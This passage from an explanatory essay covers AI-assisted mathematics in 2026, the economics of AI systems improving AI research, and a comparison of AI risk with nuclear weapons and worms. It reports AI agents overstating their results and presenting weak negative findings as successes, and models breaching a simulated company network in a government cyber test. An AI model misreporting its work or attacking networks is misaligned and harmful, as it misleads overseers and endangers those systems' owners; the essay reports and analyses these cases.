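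To prove in Lean that two even numbers add up to an even number, you first define "even" as twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, you then show that their sum is 2(m + n), citing the distributive law. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. It does not accept "clearly" or "the other cases are similar". An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Lean tracks every theorem that relies on a "sorry". If the kernel accepts a complete proof, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI wrote it.

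Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. If you defined "even" wrongly, Lean would still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A person therefore has to read the definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Lean's shared library of mathematics already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities certified the result within a day. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized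 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's unfinished 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The Jacobian result drew a similar complaint in July. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested that problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that anyone could check the answer, but it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it.

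Mathematicians want the story partly because they build new work on it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly. On a signal with a billion points, the new method would save about one step in three trillion. Aaronson expects practical uses once people understand the ideas in the papers. He concedes that people could leave the understanding to AI, and in that case a proof no person can follow might still lead to further inventions.

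### How large the change is

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Mentions are a rough guide to importance, and AI companies have good reason to target famous problems, but neither fact could easily explain a pace sixteen times the old record. The pace can't last on this list, because the remaining 68 problems would run out in about a year.

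Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues also found a share of about a fifth, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release. Some mathematicians had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, so a machine might find one by searching through an enormous number of cases without much insight, while a proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases.

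The August essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) had sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Many still fit the second group. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative. He also remarks that people say mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If we call it invention when a person applies a known idea somewhere unexpected, we should also call it invention when a machine does.

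Inventing a new branch of mathematics is a higher standard. The Algorithmic Bridge reported in August that Noam Brown of OpenAI did not think the company's model was doing that, or posing interesting conjectures. The chain of theta lifts may come closer, but mathematicians will need to understand the proof before they can judge how new it is.

Forecasters underestimated the speed of this progress. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035. Claude put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent. It would be unwise to assume that anything AI cannot do in December 2026 will stay out of its reach for long.

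### A record that AI broke without answering the question

Progress on elliptic curves has been more limited. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A simple geometric construction turns one solution into others, all in whole numbers or fractions. The "rank" of a curve is roughly how many independent solutions you need to reach all the rest. This curve has rank 1. Mathematicians do not know whether ranks can grow without limit.

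High-rank curves are slow to find. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and by the summer of 2026 the record had risen only to 29. Claude beat it in days, Bischoff reported in September in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. By mid-October, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, according to theHigherGeometer (2026). The AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered twenty years ago, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November report in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* series.

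Three steps in about three months is much faster than one step in eighteen years. But a higher record doesn't show whether ranks have a limit, and no search can settle that, because there are infinitely many curves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes high-rank curves among the open problems whose answers a computer program can check, so in that respect they are as favourable to AI as a problem can be. Easy checking made the search faster, but it didn't provide the new idea needed to settle whether ranks have a limit.

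### Physics and medicine

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check a finished proof and the work requires no laboratory. Developers can also use these checks in training to reward a model automatically when it gets something right. Williams raises the possibility that these abilities won't carry over to other tasks, and that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

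AI's advances in mathematics have carried over to at least one problem in theoretical physics. In September, Anthropic's models completed a very difficult calculation in quantum field theory, which describes subatomic particles. According to the blog Planet Musings, the result surprised the experts, but the problem was in a sense mathematical, and solving it led to no fundamental new insight into physics.

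OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result likewise did not explain turbulence, although early rumours suggested it did. In both cases people had already turned a question about nature into a well-defined mathematical problem. A physicist who wants to know which of two consistent theories describes the world usually has to wait for an experiment.

Testing AI in medicine can take years. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) published the full results of a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists with AI support. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers then needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent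 less common in the AI group, but even with so many women this difference could have been due to chance.

The Swedish AI read images rather than inventing anything, so its trial doesn't test whether AI can do medical research. But it does show how much slower checking can be in medicine than in mathematics. Lean's volunteers certified the proof of a 167-year-old conjecture in a day, while the trial took almost five years to assess one use of one product. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designs it instantly shortens the wait only from ten years to eight. This is another example of the weak-link problem, with the trial as the slow task.

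AI could still help a lot by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, though patients would still wait eight years for the first one.

Experiments also depend on skills that scientists rarely write down in full. Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists, says in *Open problems, open mathematics* that the intuition behind a new experiment "feels like witchcraft". AI has learned mathematics largely from written work, which shows nearly every step of an argument. It may have more trouble learning which cells will survive in a dish, unless it can run many experiments of its own.

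### Who chooses the problems

People chose nearly all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, and OpenAI gave its model a list of problems. People also have to prepare such lists. Quanta Magazine reported in August that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had to decide what Erdős meant when the wording was ambiguous. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that he tries to solve a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas".

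In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the mathematician Braverman (2026) wants his colleagues to decide what should happen to mathematics instead of asking what will. Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, introduces this power to decide what is interesting as "a final stronghold for human mathematicians". The argument is about who should choose, so it would apply even if AI chose better, or if mathematicians could not produce the proofs themselves.

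Whether AI could choose good questions is a separate matter. A long proof already involves choosing questions, because its author has to think of intermediate statements worth proving. Alpöge's Lean archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and he had never thought of most of them. An intermediate statement is useful if it helps reach the final goal, but mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a new conjecture is fruitful, as they did with Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's. Developers therefore have no quick way to reward a model for posing a good one.

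Whether AI can take over invention depends mostly on how often a person has to step in. A drug company can decide in almost no time that it wants a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. If one prompt then led to years of useful work, people could keep choosing every goal without slowing research. OpenAI's October results came close to this, although each run was short. The Riemann proof, the year's greatest achievement, needed a first-rate number theorist to direct the work. If most major discoveries need that kind of direction, the supply of people who can give it will still limit how many discoveries are made.

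## AI research done by AI: whether progress speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term people now use for any rapid acceleration in AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if machines can do all the research, progress will slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

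Some earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But that loop still needed engineers, and a factory had to make each new chip before anyone could use it. If AI takes over a growing share of AI research, the loop depends less on people. It can also run without new factories, because a company that halves the cost of running its models can almost immediately run twice as many copies to work on the next improvement.

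### When the loop speeds up

Software efficiency is the amount of work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power. Improving it takes research, and the easy improvements come first. Economists describe the return on this research with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles, counting all the work done on the problem so far.

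Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency because the same chips can run more of them. If r is 2, doubling the research total doubles efficiency twice, so one doubling of efficiency requires the total to grow by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but with twice as many researchers, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

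| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

With r at 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would take about 41 months. No real system can double forever, because hardware can only work so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1. Something the formula leaves out would therefore have to stop the acceleration before the 41 months are up.

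For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3, which means that doubling research raises productivity by about 25 percent. For AI progress to speed itself up, AI software would have to be far easier to improve than most things are.

### Estimates of r

Progress in AI may well speed itself up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, and adds a new one based mainly on the cost of running language models.

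| Software that researchers improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models, mainly running costs (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Tadepalli's figure comes from two growth rates. Language models have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled slightly more often than research effort has.

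Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, use central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, as they assume, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

That calculation relies on estimates in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is generous, because researchers who work at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubles the pace, the same r (about 1.4) gives a tenfold speed-up in 23 months instead of 17. The value of r matters much more: at Tadepalli's value of 1.07, each doubling takes 96 percent as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take about seven and a half years. That would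 still count as an explosion in theory, but governments would have much longer to notice it.

All these estimates come from a period when computing power was also growing very fast, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from the chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, so inventing it would have produced a smaller gain if computing power had not grown. Correcting for this would lower r. However, most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, which biases r downward.

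The measurements are also rough. Some studies estimate the number of researchers from the names on published papers. Most measure the cost of training a model to a given standard, but the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on the cost of running the model. Economists have tested the underlying formula in industries that grow by a few percent a year, which is weak support for applying it to a workforce that doubles every few months.

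### Cheap copies and capable ones

Tadepalli objects to describing AI progress with a single number, because doing so treats many poor researchers as equal to one good one. If the usual formula is right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI becomes a thousand times cheaper to run but still can't do a tenth of the tasks, the pace of research is limited by how fast people can do that tenth. If AI learns the remaining tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

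Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli puts r at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. It mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the growth of efficiency. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

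The capability figure rests on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Soon afterwards Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as near the limit of what METR could then measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

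Tadepalli calculates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people. This assumes that only long tasks are hard. But a researcher may need just twenty minutes to decide which question is worth six months of work, and an AI that can spend twenty hours repairing a program may still decide badly. METR's tasks have clear measures of success, so results on them are weak evidence of how well AI makes such decisions. Capability could therefore turn out to be the tighter limit after all.

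### What could slow the loop

Fully automated AI research could have far more workers than the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person a working day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models cost no more to run than present ones.

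These workers would need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the models they are meant to improve, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. In that case, more efficient software wouldn't help, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and final models by the same proportion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power would limit progress much less. Nobody outside the companies knows which is true. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's own scenario of full self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace.

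Making a company's staff faster doesn't speed up its overall progress by the same amount. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double a company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic's estimate implies closer to forty times, which Redwood finds much too high. Neither number comes from an experiment.

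Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. Training on tasks with checkable results avoids this problem in mathematics and programming. This method also suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. It suits biology less, so a model might become a superb AI researcher without becoming much better at designing drugs.

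Training the largest models currently takes three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that most economic models overlook this delay. An endless series of doublings can fit into 41 months only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks towards zero. In the example with r at 2, the sixth doubling takes about two months, less than a single large training run. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. If the delay doesn't shrink towards zero, progress could still accelerate enormously, but it would never shoot up towards infinity as the equations suggest.

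The last thing that could slow progress is research work that AI does badly. Bottlenecks of this kind have kept earlier automation from causing explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. The total cost falls quickly by almost half and then hardly at all. The early fall might be mistaken for the start of explosive growth.

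Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With r at about 1, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research output, which means an increase of roughly 15 percent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, their output would have risen by only 9 percent per point.

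So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But 9 percent is an average, and the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones, because going from a mediocre programmer to a reliable one saves much more time than going from a poor programmer to a mediocre one.

### What the companies report

According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code that the company added in September, up from the low single digits at the start of 2025, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. These figures measure the amount of code, not its value. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* recounts that when the increase was only eightfold, Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement". The 45-fold figure must be one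 too, because when code takes almost no effort to write, it includes a lot that nobody would have bothered with before.

A more informative figure is the share of research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it completes the work with only high-level supervision. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Claude models did the rating, and Anthropic published neither the categories nor the individual ratings, so nobody else can check whether the ratings were too high. The rise is more convincing than the level, since a constant bias in the ratings would affect both months alike.

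OpenAI's figures show a similar rise. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*,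 2026).

The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the scores, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment and could publish its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

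### When AI works alone

AI's results are much less impressive in tests without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

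*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent a broader task, which was to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, got six days for each question, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's versions.

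The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the human researchers'. Then they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times and never received a favourable one, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

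Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The result also fits the view held by two of the authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, that AI is a normal technology. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, repeated nearly all the same mistakes, and exceeding a page limit is an error regardless of the graders' preferences.

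### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

An AI can write 90 percent of a company's code while people still make most of the decisions. *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding what to try. Claude could write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person chose, and its share of the code would not measure whether the experiment was worth running.

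The agents that failed alone might also have succeeded with a supervisor. An experienced researcher could have looked at their work for five minutes on the second day, told them to use real data and reminded them that they had money left. At Anthropic, staff give Claude that kind of supervision even on the 26 percent of work that it leads. If that work took staff no time, they could do only about 35 percent more in total. To double their output, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with the rest of the work.

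The tests also require different abilities. Companies improve their models partly through many small, measurable changes, such as making a program run 3 percent faster. Agents are good at these, and the index METR used consists of tests with clear answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the NeurIPS experiment, acknowledges that agents now make progress wherever success is easy to verify. Epoch AI's test also had a measurable goal, but reaching it required a new idea.

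AI already speeds up research done with people, but in the published tests it can't yet run open-ended research alone. This feedback loop is weaker than the one in the calculations with r, which assume that AI does all the research. As long as researchers have to spot the dead ends, the number of projects they can watch limits the pace. This could change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than Anthropic's staff 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Picking a good next step is easier than noticing that a week's work has been a mistake, but the two skills are related.

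### Forecasts from November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects progress to accelerate after that and produce AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

The argument relies heavily on the example of mathematics, where AI solved hundreds of open problems within months. Critics reply that AI has not founded new branches of mathematics. Patel thinks AI companies don't need equivalent breakthroughs, because mathematicians want to understand, while a company mostly wants a method that works, even if nobody knows why. Much past progress in AI came from persistence and from combining existing ideas. Patel cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who thinks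 someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

One weakness of the comparison is that a proof can be checked with few resources, whereas testing a new way to train a large model may require training one. Epoch AI's result is also a problem for Patel's argument, because it concerns a well-defined problem with a measurable answer, where the argument predicts success. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion published eleven days later, Patel conceded that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

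Ege Erdil co-wrote the 2023 paper on explosive growth. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts the chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game on the Steam video game store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

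| | Patel, 13 November | Erdil, 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the best AI researchers | within a couple of years, possibly months | – |
| AI that matches or beats the best experts in every field | by 2030 | about 20% chance before 2029, through an intelligence explosion |
| Full automation | – | median 2040 |

The forecasts conflict less than the dates 2030 and 2040 suggest. Patel gives a date without a probability, and full automation, if it includes physical work, is harder than matching experts. Erdil's 20 percent is still a worrying chance of an unprecedented event in little more than two years. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either probability called for a serious plan.

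Others expect the change even sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that full self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend simply continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which gives such forecasts some support. But the trend is short, and METR could only place the doubling it rests on somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

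People who agree on when AI will take over AI research can still disagree about how much progress would then speed up. If r is about 1.4 and none of the possible constraints slows progress, it could be ten times as fast within two years of full automation. If r is 1.07, the same speedup would take until about 2034 even if full automation came tomorrow. To narrow this range, Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. The companies have published almost nothing about their spending on running those agents.

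## Nuclear weapons: the comparison on catastrophic danger

If AI speeds up its own development, its ability to do harm will probably grow too. Nuclear weapons already gave a few people the power to devastate the world within hours, so AI would not be the first technology able to cause a global catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, made this comparison to Canadian members of parliament, according to openparliament.ca. Bourgon conceded that many people who feared earlier technologies were wrong. But nuclear weapons proved a real danger, and governments treat them very differently from the internet.

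Unlike a nuclear weapon, which destroys things directly, an AI model would have to work through something else, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. The two bombs dropped in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, while no AI system had caused a disaster near that scale by December 2026. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is still a forecast, based mostly on what models can do in tests.

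### Feature by feature

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds AI similar to nuclear technology in that both could cause irreversible harm and have peaceful and military uses. The main difference is that AI spreads far more easily. Comparing AI only with nuclear weapons would make several of its features look newer than they are, so the table also covers pathogens and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines.

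| | Nuclear weapons | Worms and pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Nine states have done so and still have them | One student can write a worm; a pathogen usually takes a laboratory | A few companies make the best models; anyone can copy a published one |
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium, for every bomb | None for a worm; samples and equipment for a pathogen | Advanced chips, above all for training |
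| Visible tests | Yes, from across the world | No | No |
| Cost of a copy | Millions of dollars | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, plus computing power to run it |
| Civilian value | Almost none for bombs, large for reactors | Little for worms; pathogens are useful in medical research | Very large |
| Speed of improvement | Very fast until the 1950s, then slow | People write new worms; pathogens evolve | Large gains within months |
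| Acts without being used | No, except by accident | Spreads unaided, but cannot plan | An agent plans its own steps once someone starts it |

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the scarce uranium or plutonium. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project, and about four fifths of that went on plants to produce these materials. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 percent. A country that stole the designs would still have needed the material, and more of it for each additional bomb.

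The largest AI training runs also depend on a scarce input, huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. But the trained model is a file that can be copied, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Controls on chips can therefore delay the next model, but they can't stop people from copying a model whose file is already public.

Nuclear tests are hard to hide. A worldwide network of monitoring stations, set up under the test-ban treaty of 1996, detected North Korea's first test in 2006, even though the explosion was small by nuclear standards. No instrument can detect a dangerous AI model from a distance. The same data centre might train a translation model one month and one that is skilled at hacking the next, and the developers may not know what a model can do until they test it.

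Nuclear weapons also improved quickly. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and in 1954 the United States tested one a thousand times as powerful. Bombs then stopped getting much bigger because armies had little use for bigger ones. AI has no such stopping point, because customers want more capable models for ordinary work. This demand also means that a ban on AI would give up much more than a ban on bombs, which few people outside governments ever wanted to own.

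### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

People who expect governments to learn to control AI can point to the record on nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Most countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without the bomb promise not to build one and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

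The record also includes a lot of luck. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, which turned out to have been caused by sunlight on clouds. Inspections failed at times too. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA until 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

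Eighty-one years is also a short time to measure a rare risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. At 2 percent a year, the chance would have been 19 percent. So the record rules out a very high yearly risk, but not one that would make nuclear war likely within a century or two.

The peace also depended on there being few nuclear powers. If each of nine states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war in any year, the total risk would be just under 1 percent a year. If a thousand groups had such weapons and were equally careful, the chance that at least one would use them within a year would be 63 percent. States also have territory that an enemy can strike in retaliation, while an anonymous gang of hackers does not. Deterrence would therefore do much less to prevent misuse of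 AI, though most such misuse would cause far less damage than a nuclear war.

### Programs and germs that copy themselves

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread through the early internet by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in common software. It was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, usually not install another. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result to keep the program out, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when the check found a copy. This was so often that copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The program is usually estimated to have infected about 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers.

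Morris apparently didn't intend to damage anything, but he couldn't recall the worm once he had released it. Pathogens have always had the same properties. They copy themselves without further help or instructions, whatever the person who released them intended. They also evolve, which is why influenza vaccines need regular updating.

But the Morris worm had a fixed set of methods. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed it within days and circulated patches that protected computers against it. A virus can evade a vaccine only through random mutation. An AI agent can study a network that its developers have never seen, work out where it might be weak and write a new tool to break in. If that fails, it can try something else. This ability to plan is new. An agent might also do this in pursuit of aims that nobody gave it, but the danger described here requires only a person with bad intentions.

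### The test network that lasted one attempt

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is the best public evidence of how far this ability has come. The institute, part of the British government, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In its earlier simulations, the designers left a way in for the models to find. They left none in Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices.

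| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

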